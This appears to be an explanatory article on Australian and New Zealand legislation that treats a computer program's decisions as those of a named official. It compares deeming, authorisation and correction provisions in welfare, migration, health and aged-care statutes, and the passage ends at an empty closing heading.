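# Statutes that treat an automated system's decision as an official's decision

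## Official powers, computer programs and deemed decisions

Governments make many routine decisions by computer. A program calculates a rate of benefit or grants a visa, and no official looks at the individual case. But the legislation usually gives the power to decide to a person, such as a minister, a department head or an officer of a certain rank. Australia and New Zealand have dealt with this mismatch through Acts that permit the official to use a computer program. Many of these Acts also treat the program's output as the official's own decision.

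The practice predates the current interest in AI. Justice Melissa Perry, in *iDecide* (2019), a speech to immigration lawyers, dates Australia's first automated decision-making to 1994, at the Department of Veterans' Affairs. The country's social security legislation has provided for decisions by computer program since 2001. In *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of federal legislation that authorised automated decisions, in fields including migration, biosecurity and aged care.

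Suppose an Act provides that the Secretary of a department may suspend a welfare payment if the recipient fails to return a review form by the due date. The morning after the due date, a program searches the department's records, finds no form, stops the payment and prints a letter bearing the Secretary's name. No official has considered the recipient's case. The recipient had returned the form on time, but a clerk had scanned it to the wrong file.

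### Who holds the power, and what makes a decision valid

Officials need legal authority for everything they do, unlike private citizens, who may do anything the law does not forbid. The NSW Ombudsman's *The new machinery of government* treats this need for authority as the principle underlying the rest of administrative law, the body of law that governs public power. Parliament usually supplies the authority by giving a power to the holder of an office, to a body set up for the purpose, or to people whom a named official appoints. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle* (2022) adds that whoever receives the power must, on the face of it, exercise it personally, which is the rule that causes trouble for computers. If the holder abandons the power to someone else, the result is invalid. In the example, the power belongs to the Secretary,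 the responsible official.

A decision can be unlawful even if the official had the power to make it. The NSW Ombudsman teaches public servants ten requirements for a lawful decision, including legal authority, fair process, relevant evidence and adequate records. Many powers also carry a discretion, meaning that the official must judge between two or more lawful outcomes. The word "may" in the benefits Act indicates a discretion, since the Secretary could continue the payment for someone who is in hospital. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, says that an official with a discretion must consider individual circumstances and be ready to depart from a general policy. An official who applies the policy blindly "fetters" the discretion and acts unlawfully.

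People can challenge a decision in two main ways, judicial review and merits review. On judicial review, a court examines whether the decision was lawful, meaning that the official stayed within the power, followed a fair procedure and reached a result within the range of reasonable responses. Merits review also considers whether the decision was the best one, which a court does not ordinarily do on judicial review. In Australia, a tribunal takes the decision-maker's place and looks for the "correct or preferable" decision, so it could find that the form had arrived and restore the payment itself.

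Both usually start from a "decision", which is a technical term. In *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* (1990), the High Court held that a decision, for the purposes of Australia's main judicial review statute, the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, is generally final or operative and determines the matter. If the Secretary stopped the payment, that would seem to qualify. A program's note to an officer that a form is missing would not, because the officer still has to decide what to do about it.

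### Delegation and the Carltona principle

No Secretary could deal with every late form, so statutes often let the official delegate a power, which means formally transferring its exercise to someone else. The delegate acts in their own name and on their own judgement, and the Australian Government Solicitor explains that the decision is legally the delegate's. Under section 34A of Australia's Acts Interpretation Act 1901, if a power depends on a person's "opinion, belief or state of mind", the delegate acts on their own. The Secretary may issue guidelines and may still decide cases in person, but cannot tell the delegate what to decide unless the legislation allows it.

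Section 34AB of the same Act deems the delegate's exercise of the power to be the delegator's, but only for the purposes of the Act that allowed the delegation. The aim is to stop a disappointed applicant from asking the delegator for a fresh decision. Under other legislation, including the judicial review statute, the decision remains the delegate's. Treating one person's decision as another's is therefore an ordinary device in Australian law, but it ordinarily applies only for limited purposes.

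The second route, the Carltona principle, needs no formal transfer of power. It comes from *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works*, a 1943 English case about the wartime requisition of a factory. A civil servant had made the order, although the regulations gave that power to the Commissioners of Works, whose head was a minister. The Court of Appeal upheld the order. It reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one, and that they answer to Parliament for what their officials do. The officer acts as the minister's alter ego and signs in the minister's name, and the law treats the act as the minister's own. The High Court of Australia applied the same reasoning to the Commissioner of Taxation in *O'Reilly v State Bank of Victoria Commissioners* (1983), since no commissioner could personally handle millions of assessments.

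The official named in the statute must exercise some powers personally. In *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held invalid the order under which the authorities detained Gerry Adams without trial in 1973. A junior minister had signed the order, but the legislation required that it appear "to the Secretary of State" that the detainee was involved in terrorism, and there was no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered the case. Lord Kerr's provisional view was that judges should decide whether Carltona applies by looking at the legislation's framework and language and the gravity of the consequences, without presuming that it does. In the Australian case *Davis* (2023), as Bar News (2023) reported, the High Court confirmed that only the immigration minister could exercise a certain public-interest power, and not a delegate or a departmental officer acting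 on the minister's behalf.

### Why a computer program fits neither route

A delegate must be a legal person, meaning a human being or an entity, such as a corporation, that can hold powers and answer for obligations. The NSW Ombudsman concludes that nobody can delegate a statutory function to a machine. A program also has no opinion or belief to which section 34A could apply. Carltona needs no written instrument, so it looks more promising, but it assumes that an officer makes the decision. In *Medieval institutions and god-like technology*, an essay on the doctrine's future, Illingworth identifies the biggest obstacle as *Oladehinde*, a House of Lords case on deportation. Lord Griffiths there required the decision to be made by "a person of suitable seniority" for whom the minister accepts responsibility, and a program has no office or seniority.

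Perry concluded in 2019 that one cannot assume that authority for human officers or delegates extends to an automated system. Sales made the same point about English law in 2025, in nearly the same words. Both were speaking outside court, so their statements are not rulings, but a cautious department would be unlikely to ignore them.

The NSW Ombudsman sees some room to argue that, if practical necessity excuses an official from performing every step in person, a machine may help just as a clerk may. Officials already rely on calculators, measuring devices and medical reports, and nobody thinks the device or the doctor has made the decision. However, the official must keep control throughout, and convenience is not necessity. It is also doubtful whether the principle covers help with anything discretionary. The argument works quite well for a program that searches for the form and reports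 to an officer, but much less well for one that stops the payment with nobody involved.

The kind of program also matters. A rules-based system applies conditions that people wrote in advance, so the same inputs always give the same result. For example, it might suspend a payment whenever the due date has passed and the file holds no form. According to the Attorney-General's Department, most automated decisions in the Australian federal government come from fairly simple systems like this. A machine-learning system derives its rules from patterns in past data. It might use thousands of earlier cases to estimate whether a recipient who hasn't returned the form has probably stopped qualifying, and even its programmers may be unable to explain a particular result. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. An agent told to keep the benefit rolls accurate might search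 the mailroom's records, write to the recipient, query another agency's database and then suspend the payment, without anyone having set that sequence in advance.

The rules-based system may be too rigid to allow for discretion, because the program will suspend the hospital patient every time unless someone thought to write an exception. Machine learning may be able to take account of more of the circumstances, but Sales doubts that present AI is suited to evaluative judgements, such as whether someone is of good character. He suggests that where a power is discretionary, the rule against fettering may limit AI to an advisory role, for example by flagging concerns for an official to examine.

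### Deeming, and the other things a statute can do

Parliament can override these difficulties, for example with a deeming provision, a rule that the law must treat one thing as another. Lawyers call the result a legal fiction, and everyone involved may know that it is untrue. The UK Supreme Court considered one in *Fowler v Commissioners for Her Majesty’s Revenue and Customs* (2020). British income tax law treats certain employed seabed divers as running a business, apparently because they used to pay their own costs and deserved the more generous expenses rules of the self-employed. A diver resident in South Africa argued that the fiction also made him self-employed under a tax treaty, which would have exempted his earnings from British tax, but the court disagreed.

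Lord Briggs collected the guidance that judges use. They should identify the purpose of the fiction and apply it as far as that purpose extends. They should avoid unjust or absurd results unless clear words require them. Within those limits, they should accept whatever would inevitably follow if the fiction were true. Lord Asquith said in 1951 that a court that must "imagine a certain state of affairs" may not then refuse to accept what follows from it.

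In the case of the suspended benefit, the fiction clearly implies at least that a decision exists and that the Secretary made it. It is less clear whether the law must also pretend that the Secretary read the file or thought about whether the recipient was in hospital. A court would have to work that out from the purpose of the particular provision. Perry calls such provisions "highly artificial constructs" and expects that more sophisticated approaches may be necessary once people litigate them.

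Deeming is also only part of what a statute on automated decisions may contain. Four functions are worth keeping apart:

- **Authorisation.** An authorising provision permits the Secretary to use the program to exercise the power.
- **Attribution.** A deeming provision assigns the output to the Secretary, whatever produced it.
- **Duties on those who run the system.** One option that the Attorney-General's Department has put forward would require whoever controls a system to take reasonable steps to ensure that its decisions rest on grounds an officer could have used.
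- **Correction.** The Act may let a human official make a substituted decision in place of the computer's.

An Act can do only the first two. The Secretary would then have permission to use the program, and its output would count as the Secretary's decision, but the Act would not require anyone to test whether the program can find misfiled forms. Correction provisions also vary. Some might cover only decisions that are wrong in law or fact. Others might extend to lawful but undesirable decisions, or allow a change only in the person's favour. Most existing Australian schemes do not require the official to substitute a decision even after someone has found the error, and most do not specify the date from which the new decision takes effect. That date could determine whether the recipient ever receives the missed payments.

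### Three legal results of one suspension

If the Act has no provision for computers, a court might hold that the suspension is not a decision. In *Pintarich* (2018), a majority of the Full Federal Court took that view of a computer-generated tax letter, because a decision needs a mental process of reaching a conclusion. On this reading, the recipient never lost the entitlement, and the department has merely stopped paying. But a tribunal with power to review "decisions" may have nothing to review, and statutory rights to reasons generally depend on a decision as well. The recipient may have to go to court to recover the money. People can also lose out when the computer errs in their favour, since the department can disown the letter.

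An act can also be unlawful, without being a legal nullity, because no human mind was applied to it. Revenue NSW, a state agency, used an automated process to issue garnishee orders, which take a debt directly from someone's bank account or wages. As iTnews reported in *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system*, counsel advised the state Ombudsman that the orders were unlawful because no authorised person had reached the state of satisfaction required by the legislation through their own reasoning. No court has adopted that opinion on those facts, but the episode shows that an agency can run such a system for years on doubtful legal authority.

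A deeming provision makes the suspension the Secretary's decision, but does not make it valid. The Act allowed suspension only if the recipient failed to return the form, and the recipient had returned it, so the Secretary has probably acted outside the power. The program also considered nothing else, which may have fettered the Secretary's discretion. But because there is now a decision to challenge, the recipient has the same access to judicial review, and to merits review where the Act provides it, as if the Secretary had made the decision personally. The duty to give reasons also falls on the Secretary. The Attorney-General's Department considers that anyone entitled to reasons for a human decision should be entitled to them for an automated one, and probably already is.

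Giving those reasons may be awkward, because somebody has to reconstruct them from the program's records. English courts generally resist new reasons that an official produces after a challenge begins. Sales thinks courts could be somewhat more receptive where a system cannot provide reasons immediately, but that they should take particular care if the accountable official cannot say why the system reached its result.

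The remaining possibility is that the suspension is an act of the department but of no identifiable officer. The department did stop the payment, and the state is responsible in a loose sense. But the Act gave the power to the Secretary, not the department, so the suspension is valid only if some chain of authority leads back to the Secretary, and using a program has broken the usual ones. It is also unclear who should sign a statement of reasons. The route to court may be uncertain too, because section 75(v) of the Australian Constitution lets people seek certain orders from the High Court against an "officer of the Commonwealth". The law firm Hall & Wilcox, in a paper on the adequacy of judicial review as a means of overseeing the use of automation, notes that courts have taken this to mean someone whom the Commonwealth appointed, pays and can remove. A computer hardly fits that description.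 A deeming provision may supply an officer, though the firm still sees a need to clarify the review rights of the people affected.

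## What the Australian statutes say

Australia's deeming provisions usually state that a computer program's decision "is taken to be" the decision of a named official, and they tend not to use the word "deem". Parliament has added these provisions one Act at a time since 2001, and their differences can determine whether anyone has to correct a mistake. Section 101B of the National Health Act 1953, which applies to the part of the Act on subsidised medicines, is a good one to read closely because it has most of the components found in the others and is only about a page long.

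### Section 101B of the National Health Act

AustLII's *National Health Act 1953* (1953), part of a free online law library, gives the section's text as it stood in April 2024. The first three subsections permit the health minister, the Secretary of the health department and the Chief Executive Medicare, an official in the payments agency Services Australia, to "arrange for the use" of computer programs. Each may do so for any purpose for which he or she "may or must take administrative action" under that part of the Act.

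Suppose a pharmacist claims payment for a medicine, and a program operating under the Chief Executive Medicare's arrangement misreads the date on the prescription and rejects the claim. The deeming provision in section 101B covers only what a program does under such an arrangement. If nobody had made an arrangement, or if the program had gone beyond it, section 101B would not support the rejection, and the difficulties with delegation and the Carltona principle would return. Yet the section does not require the arrangement to be in writing.

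The arrangement must also place the program under somebody's control. The Chief Executive Medicare and the Secretary each control the programs they arrange for. A program that the minister arranges for is under the Secretary's control, but the law attributes its actions to the minister. Under the child support legislation, the Secretary of the department makes the arrangement, but the Child Support Registrar controls the program, and its decisions count as the Registrar's.

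"Administrative action" includes making a decision, exercising any power, complying with any obligation, and doing anything else related to these. In the pharmacist's case, the program might check the claim against a register, ask for a copy of the prescription, reject the claim and send a notice. Only the rejection looks like a "decision" in the sense of *Bond*, but section 101B covers all four steps. Other Acts refer only to decisions. The Attorney-General's Department found federal legislation inconsistent and unclear about whether the authority to automate extends beyond decisions.

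Subsection (4), the deeming provision, treats the "responsible person", the official whose arrangement it was, as having taken the action, so the rejection counts as the Chief Executive Medicare's. It does so only for the purposes of that Part of the Act and the instruments made for it. The judicial review statute lies outside the Part, so the wording does not settle whether a court must treat the rejection as the Chief Executive's act under that statute, though a court may well do so. Section 34AB of the Acts Interpretation Act has a similar limit, but it concerns human delegates, and when a program has acted there is no delegate to whom the decision could be attributed instead.

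Under subsection (5), the responsible person may make a substituted decision if satisfied that the program's decision "is incorrect". The misread date would presumably qualify, but it is less clear that a lawful but harsh decision would. The responsible person need not use this power, which covers only decisions, although programs may take any kind of administrative action. The subsection does not specify when the new decision takes effect. A note refers readers who want to challenge the substituted decision to the Act's review provisions.

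Section 101B does not exclude discretionary powers. It also does not require anyone to test the program or tell the public that it is in use.

### Section 6A and the two-part model

Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, a study of federal legislation on automated decisions, describe the standard form as a single section with two parts, one authorising the use of a computer program and the other attributing its decisions to an official. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 is an early example. Its first part lets the Secretary arrange for programs under the Secretary's control to be used for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions under the social security law. The second part treats the program's decision as the Secretary's. Services Australia still cited the section in its online manual in February 2026.

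Parliament passed section 6A in a 2001 Act about recovering welfare debts. According to the explanatory memorandum, the government's document explaining the bill, a program would automatically deduct money from the payments of people with outstanding debts. But section 6A applies to every decision that the Secretary may make under the social security law, including discretionary ones, so it would cover the suspension over the misfiled form.

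The same bill added a nearly identical provision to the family assistance legislation, as section 223. It also covers decisions that "any other officer" may make, but attributes all of them to the Secretary. According to a note, "decision" includes doing any act or thing, so a two-part provision can apply very widely if the Act already defines its terms broadly. Parliament used almost the same form for superannuation contributions in 2003, consumer credit in 2009 and child support in 2012.

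Jobberns and Guihot looked for parliamentary debate about these provisions and usually found little or none. Before the child support amendments passed in 2012, Senator Fifield told the Senate of "a gap in my knowledge" about what automated decision-making involved, and said he hoped to ask the minister at the next estimates hearing. Jobberns and Guihot found no record that anyone followed this up.

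The explanatory memoranda offer some help with interpretation. The 2012 memorandum described the child support provisions as "intended only to confirm the validity of fully automated decisions", and not to deal with programs that merely assist an official. According to the memorandum to the Paid Parental Leave Act 2010, the purpose of the deeming was to ensure that people could seek review of a computer-generated decision. Jobberns and Guihot object that this understates the effect of the provision. The stated purpose is still useful evidence, because a court deciding how far to take a legal fiction begins with the fiction's purpose. If the purpose is to preserve review, a court has less reason to treat the Secretary as having personally weighed the evidence.

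### Visa decisions

Parliament added sections 495A and 495B to the Migration Act 1958 in 2001, the same year as section 6A (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026, version for 4 June 2026). Section 495A lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs under the minister's control to make decisions, exercise powers, comply with obligations and do anything related. The minister is taken to have done whatever the program did.

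These powers must come from the "designated migration law", which includes most of the rules on applying for visas, processing applications and granting or refusing them. The definition leaves out section 48B, which lets the minister personally allow someone to apply again for a protection visa. However, the minister can expand their own authority to automate by designating any other provision of the Act or regulations in a legislative instrument, without asking Parliament to pass an amendment.

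Section 495A does not restrict programs to decisions that favour the applicant. In 2018 Michael Pezzullo, then head of the Department of Home Affairs, described a "golden rule" that a human would always make the decision to deny a visa. Jobberns and Guihot point out that this rule is a matter of departmental discretion, so a later secretary could reverse it.

The rules for human delegates are stricter in one respect. Under section 497, a delegate may leave every task in a visa application to others except "the taking of a decision in each case", whereas a program operating under section 495A can take that decision with no official involved in the case.

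The Act also has a rule about a human delegate's state of mind that it lacks for programs. Many visas have a health criterion, and the minister may delegate the question of whether an applicant meets it. If the delegate is satisfied, section 496 provides that the minister "is satisfied" too. Section 495A treats the minister as having made a decision or exercised a power when a program does so, but does not mention satisfaction. One could argue that Parliament knew how to attribute a state of mind and chose not to do so for programs. But a power to grant a visa when satisfied of certain things is hard to exercise without being satisfied of them, so section 495A could also be read as implying that the minister is satisfied. The wording is compatible with both readings.

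Section 495B sets unusually narrow conditions for replacing a program's decision. The minister needs a certificate, specific to that program and decision, stating that the program "was not functioning correctly". The new decision must be one the minister could have made under the same provision, and it must be more favourable to the applicant. Even then, the minister has no duty to consider using the power.

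Section 495B might not help when a program is based on a mistaken view of the law. Suppose that a visa requires two years' work experience, and the department's programmers misread the regulations and count only full-time work. The program then refuses a part-time worker, as they intended, so it has arguably functioned correctly. By contrast, the word "incorrect" in section 101B clearly covers the error. Even without section 495B, the worker might have other remedies, such as review by a tribunal. The minister cannot, however, use section 495B to take away a visa that a faulty program granted.

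### Aged care

The Aged Care Act 2024 has the most detailed provisions of the four, in the version published for its commencement on 1 November 2025 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). Under section 582, the "System Governor", who is the head of the federal health department, may arrange in writing for programs to take administrative action under the System Governor's "oversight", where the older Acts have "control". The Act doesn't explain the difference, but "oversight" seems to be the weaker word.

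The Act lists the powers a program may exercise, including classifying the level of care a person needs, setting the person's priority, allocating places, calculating funding and publishing star ratings for providers. The minister may add to the list by making rules. Section 582 applies only to action that the System Governor "must" take, so a court might read it as excluding wholly optional powers. That reading would still leave some discretion within the section, because an official who must make a decision may still have to use judgement about what to decide.

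The deeming provision treats the program's action as the System Governor's "for all purposes". This wording is broader than section 101B's, and probably resolves the doubt about whether the attribution applies under the judicial review statute. It is weaker support for inferring that the System Governor must be treated as having considered the file, because it extends the fiction to more legal settings without specifying which mental acts the fiction includes.

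The System Governor may substitute a new action if satisfied that the program's action "is not correct". Unlike section 101B, the Act covers actions of every kind and sets when the new action takes effect, which is the date of the original action unless the System Governor chooses a later day. If a program classified someone at too low a level in March and an official corrected the level in June, the correction would normally date back to March. The System Governor must notify the person within 14 days and explain how to ask for reconsideration.

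The condition that the action be incorrect still matters because, where the rules require officials to adopt whatever level an algorithm produces, a result can be legally correct even if an experienced assessor thinks the person needs more help. This may have contributed to the dispute over the home-care assessment tool. Brown reported in *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* that the dispute ended with the minister agreeing to human review in extenuating circumstances.

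Unlike the three other provisions, section 583 requires the System Governor to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that a program takes only action that the System Governor could validly take. In *Automating administrative processes*, its guidance on the Act, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing accepts that the System Governor is responsible for the program's actions and decisions. But a failure to take reasonable steps does not invalidate what the program did, and according to a note to the section, an action may be invalid even if the System Governor has taken them. A person with a wrong classification would therefore gain little by proving that nobody had tested the program, and would have to show some other legal error.

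The System Governor must also publish a statement that identifies the provisions under which programs operate. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) identifies these provisions and explains that programs decide classification only for ongoing residential care and ongoing home support, while human assessors make the other classification decisions. It also states that senior executives in the health department, acting as the System Governor's delegates, made some of the arrangements for using programs, and that officials at Services Australia and the Department of Veterans' Affairs made the others. A program's output is still the System Governor's action, although the person who approved the program may work in a different department.

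The statement need not explain how a program works or how often it errs. The department's annual report may include some of this information, since it must give the number and kinds of substituted actions and the kinds of action that turned out to be incorrect. It will cover only errors that somebody noticed and, for the substitutions, chose to correct.

The table compares the four sets of provisions. It leaves out duties under other laws, such as most agencies' general duty under the Freedom of Information Act 1982 to publish information they use in making decisions.

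| | Social security, s 6A | Migration, ss 495A–495B | National Health Act, s 101B | Aged care, ss 582–583 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may authorise a program** | Secretary | Minister | Minister, Secretary or Chief Executive Medicare | System Governor, in writing |
| **Powers covered** | Any decision the Secretary may make under the social security law | Decisions, powers, obligations and related acts under the designated migration law | Decisions, powers, obligations and related acts under the part on subsidised medicines | Decisions, powers, duties and related acts under listed provisions, which rules may extend |
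| **Is discretion excluded?** | No | No, apart from the minister's personal power in s 48B | No | No, but only action that the System Governor "must" take |
| **Duty to keep the program correct** | None | None | None | All reasonable steps to ensure that its actions are ones the System Governor could validly take |
| **When a human may substitute a decision** | No rule in the section | A certificate states that the program malfunctioned, and the new decision favours the applicant | The responsible person is satisfied that the decision is incorrect | The System Governor is satisfied that the action is not correct |
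| **Must anyone publish the use?** | No | No | No | Yes, on the department's website, with corrections in the annual report |

### Report 46 and what Parliament adopted

The first of these provisions preceded the main official advice on the subject, *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision Making*, which the Administrative Review Council issued as its Report 46 in November 2004. The council advised the Attorney-General on administrative law. Its report concentrated on rules-based expert systems, although the council knew that agencies might one day use neural networks.

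The council saw a good case for automation. It thought legislation had become so complex that officials were likely to make errors. They had to deal with frequent amendments, and sometimes with different rules for different periods, despite heavy workloads and high staff turnover. An expert system could help. The council also recognised that officials who relied on such systems might lose the skill to make the decisions themselves.

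The report's main limit, as Jobberns and Guihot summarise it, was that a computer should make the final decision only if the decision involves no discretion. For other decisions, a program could assist an official. Under Principle 5, using an expert system to make a decision, rather than to help someone make it, should be authorised by legislation. The council also recommended an independent panel to find errors in automated systems as early as possible.

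Parliament has largely followed Principle 5, because an authorising provision gives legislative approval. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's later guide for agencies recommends that the provision also name the position of the person with ultimate responsibility, and all four Acts do this.

The limit on discretion has had much less effect on legislation. Of the 35 pieces of legislation that Jobberns and Guihot examined, only three restricted the use of programs for discretionary decisions. All three deal with compensation and benefits for veterans and members of the defence force. Parliament debated them in 2017, during the controversy over Robodebt, the automated scheme for raising welfare debts, and several members wanted to avoid repeating it. According to a supplementary memorandum, a program could not decide whether a person's employment had contributed to an injury or disease, and could not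 reject a claim for liability. A veteran may therefore receive a favourable decision from a program, but only a human can refuse liability.

This shows that drafters can write such a limit without much difficulty. Sections 6A and 495A understandably began without one, since both predate the report. But Parliament amended section 495A in 2005 and 2015, and it still has no general exclusion for discretionary powers. Section 101B dates from a 2016 bill, twelve years after the report. Two ministers assured Parliament, in identical words, that automated processing under that bill would reduce errors and make decisions "uniform and fair". Uniformity is an advantage when the rules leave only one right answer, but less obviously so when the official is supposed to respond to individual circumstances.

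The report's views on discretion take effect mainly through parliamentary scrutiny and official guidance. The Attorney-General's Department notes that the Senate committees that examine bills and delegated legislation frequently rely on Report 46 when a proposal involves automation. The Ombudsman's guide also advises against automating decisions that require judgement. Neither the committees' scrutiny nor the guide gives a person affected by a decision a legal ground for challenging it, although the ordinary rule against fettering a discretion may.

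Parliament has begun to write more about correctness and openness into the legislation itself. The department observes that recent Acts tend to combine the standard authority with safeguards. It cites a 2024 Act that set up a register of the sender names on text messages. Under that Act, the chair of the communications regulator must publish a notice of any automation arrangement and the provisions it covers. The Aged Care Act continues this trend. But the new safeguards apply only under the Acts that contain them, and none of the four Acts in the table creates the independent panel that the council wanted.

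### How many Acts have such provisions

The department's count of 46, from November 2024, is the latest official one. It came from a desktop review that looked for authorising provisions in primary legislation, so it does not show how many of them come with a deeming provision.

Jobberns and Guihot published their lower figure of 35 in the same year. They searched the federal legislation register for phrases such as "use of computer programs" and "computerised decisions", then traced each provision to the bill that introduced it. Their total includes several export control orders, which are not Acts. The search would tend to miss provisions with unusual wording. The Australian Passports Act 2005, for example, refers to "methods (including technologies)", and business names legislation includes "processes to assist decision making". Such differences may explain much of the gap between the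 two figures.

Neither count measures how much government decision-making is automated. A single provision such as section 6A covers the whole of the social security law, while another may cover a small licensing scheme, and an agency may never use the authority it has. The department's count also predates the Aged Care Act 2024, which received assent in December 2024. The total may not have changed much, though, because the department had already listed aged care among the fields with such provisions. The government is working on a general framework to replace this piecemeal approach, and the private member's bill described in Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) would require the government to adopt one.

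## What the New Zealand statutes say

New Zealand's welfare legislation, like section 6A of the Australian Act, combines an authorising provision with a deeming provision. But the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) must meet several conditions before it approves a system, and the law does not name the official who is treated as making the decision. In 2026 Parliament extended these provisions from a few kinds of decision to most of the support that MSD administers.

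### From customs to welfare

When New Zealand's Parliament added sections 363A to 363D to the *Social Security Act 2018* (2018) in 2023, the Immigration Act 2009 and the Customs and Excise Act 2018 already allowed automated systems to make some official decisions. Notes in the Social Security Act, as it stood on 4 September 2026, match the new sections to sections 295 to 299 of the Customs and Excise Act. Sections 295 and 296 correspond to section 363A, and sections 297, 298 and 299 each correspond to one of the other new sections.

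At first MSD could use the power only for child support, which it counts as income when it works out a benefit. The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2023) announced that a system would match child support payments to MSD's clients and count the payments as income over four or five weeks. The change affected about 50,800 families a year. MSD had estimated that automation would avoid the need to hire about 150 full-time staff, according to its *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025).

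MSD automated much more than child support. A briefing in the Ministry of Social Development's *Official Information Act request* (2025) shows that officials told the minister in 2024 that the ministry made automated decisions in 33 processes. Yet according to the impact statement, clear legislative authority existed only for some child support payments, and some of the other processes involved discretionary decisions. A later *Official Information Act request* (2025) from the Ministry of Social Development shows that in October 2025 the ministry's website still listed only two automated processes: the child support system and the 26-week renewal of Jobseeker Support, the main unemployment benefit. MSD had chosen to apply its publication rules only to new processes, which may explain much of the difference.

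The 2026 Act therefore gave a legal basis to much existing practice. It does not seem to cover earlier decisions, because MSD told Parliament that the bill had no retrospective effect.

### Approval and attribution

Section 363A lets MSD approve the use of an "automated electronic system" by a "specified person". A specified person is MSD's chief executive or anyone acting under the chief executive's delegation, and a delegate need not be a public servant. The system may make decisions, exercise powers, comply with obligations and take related actions, much as a program may under section 101B of Australia's National Health Act.

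MSD may approve only a system that it controls. MSD must also be satisfied that the system can do the task "with reasonable reliability" and that its use is consistent with a published standard on automated decisions. At least one person must always be available to do the task in place of the system.

If MSD approved a system with no evidence that it was reliable, a client could argue that the approval was invalid because the reliability condition had not been met. The deeming provision might then not apply, because it covers only the use of a system "under this section". Under Australia's Aged Care Act, by contrast, a failure to take reasonable steps does not invalidate what a program did.

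A single official would satisfy the wording of the requirement for an available person. That official might deal with an unusual case but could do little if the whole system failed. The requirement does not give clients a right to have a person decide their case, and it cannot mean that MSD must keep enough staff to replace its systems. The ministry rejected having people process every yearly benefit review because it could not employ enough of them. It also estimated that manually granting the Winter Energy Payment, a heating supplement with over 900,000 recipients, would take about 600 staff eight weeks.

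Under the deeming provision, section 363A(7), a decision made using an approved system "must be treated for all purposes as if it were made" by a specified person whom the relevant provision authorises or requires to make it. The same rule applies to powers, obligations and related actions. The phrase "for all purposes" also appears in Australia's Aged Care Act, and it avoids the doubt that section 101B leaves about other statutes.

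But the person treated as making the decision is hypothetical. If a system suspends a benefit, the law treats the suspension as the act of somebody with the power to suspend it, and many delegates may have that power. This establishes that someone with authority made a decision, but the client cannot tell from it who that person was. The chief executive is the obvious candidate, as the source of every delegation, but the Act does not require the decision to be attributed to the chief executive.

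The subsection also doesn't mention states of mind. Under section 310N, for example, MSD must continue a benefit after a review if it "is satisfied" that the client's circumstances have not changed in a relevant way. When a client confirms this online and the system continues the payments, no official has been satisfied of this. As with Australia's section 495A, the wording leaves it unclear whether the law treats MSD as satisfied in such cases, though automated reviews could hardly work unless it did.

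### Correction, appeal and publication

Under section 363C, a specified person may replace the system's decision with one that is more favourable to the client and that the same provision would have allowed. Nobody has to show that the system malfunctioned or that its decision was incorrect, so an official could replace a decision that was lawful but harsh. This is more generous than any of the Australian rules on substituted decisions described above.

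However, the section does not require the official to use the power, and it does not specify when the new decision takes effect. It also lets an official vary the terms or conditions of the system's decision, and the variation need not favour the client. MSD can in any case reduce or cancel a benefit through its ordinary powers of review.

Section 363D gives people the same rights of appeal and review, "if any", as they would have had against a human decision. The client with the misfiled form could therefore challenge the suspension as though an official had ordered it. As an exception, MSD may review how it counted certain child support payments as income only on grounds listed in the Act. The Australian provisions mostly leave readers to infer that the same rights apply.

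Section 363B requires MSD to publish details of each automated arrangement in the Gazette and on a free website as soon as practicable. The details must identify the decision and the system that will make it. Failure to publish does not by itself invalidate the use of the system.

The published information can lack detail. A *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) in the New Zealand Gazette, dated 1 July, announced automated reviews of two benefits for people caring for other people's children. It lists what the system will do, but does not name the system or explain how it works. Readers can learn that the system may suspend payments, but little that would help them judge whether it does so reliably.

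### What section 36 changed in 2026

Section 36 of the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026* came into force on 1 July 2026. It mainly widened the meaning of "specified provision", which determines what MSD may automate. The definition now covers the legislation that MSD administers, through a cross-reference to Schedule 3, and any "administrative programme", meaning social assistance that MSD provides without a basis in legislation.

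MSD wanted authority across its whole portfolio. Its 2024 briefing gave two examples that the Social Security Act alone would not cover: the Veteran's Pension, which has its own Act, and the ministry's employment assistance programme. It is unusual to extend a deeming provision to programmes outside legislation, because officials may have no statutory power under them. Clients of such a programme may also gain little from section 363D, which preserves existing rights of appeal but does not create new ones.

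Section 36 also repealed section 363A(3). MSD's notice about the two children's benefits cites that subsection as the source of its power, although the repeal took effect on the date of the notice. The mistake probably does not matter, since section 363A(1) still allowed MSD to approve the system. It is still awkward, because the notice is one of the few documents that tell the public which decisions a computer makes.

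The other changes concern the standard that every system must meet. MSD previously had to consult the Privacy Commissioner about the standard. Now it must also consult the Human Rights Commission and anyone else it considers appropriate, though it does not need their agreement. MSD had already consulted the commission when it first developed the standard.

The standard must now address seven topics:

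- accuracy and reliability
- bias and discrimination
- legal and policy considerations
- fraud considerations
- transparency
- human oversight
- compliance and assurance

MSD published a revised standard on 7 May 2026, about three weeks before the bill passed. The standard already had a section on each of these topics, under almost identical headings. The amendment prevents MSD from dropping a topic later, but it required nothing new at the time and sets no minimum content for any topic.

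When the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) consulted other agencies in 2024, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, the Department of Internal Affairs and the Public Service Commission all preferred more detailed legislation on what MSD's standard must contain. The Privacy Commissioner's office also suggested putting the entire standard into secondary legislation and creating a statutory mechanism to hold MSD to it. MSD objected that this would make the rules too hard to change as the technology developed. It also decided against external compliance reviews, citing their cost and a shortage of skilled reviewers, so its own staff still check compliance.

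### Turning discretion into duty

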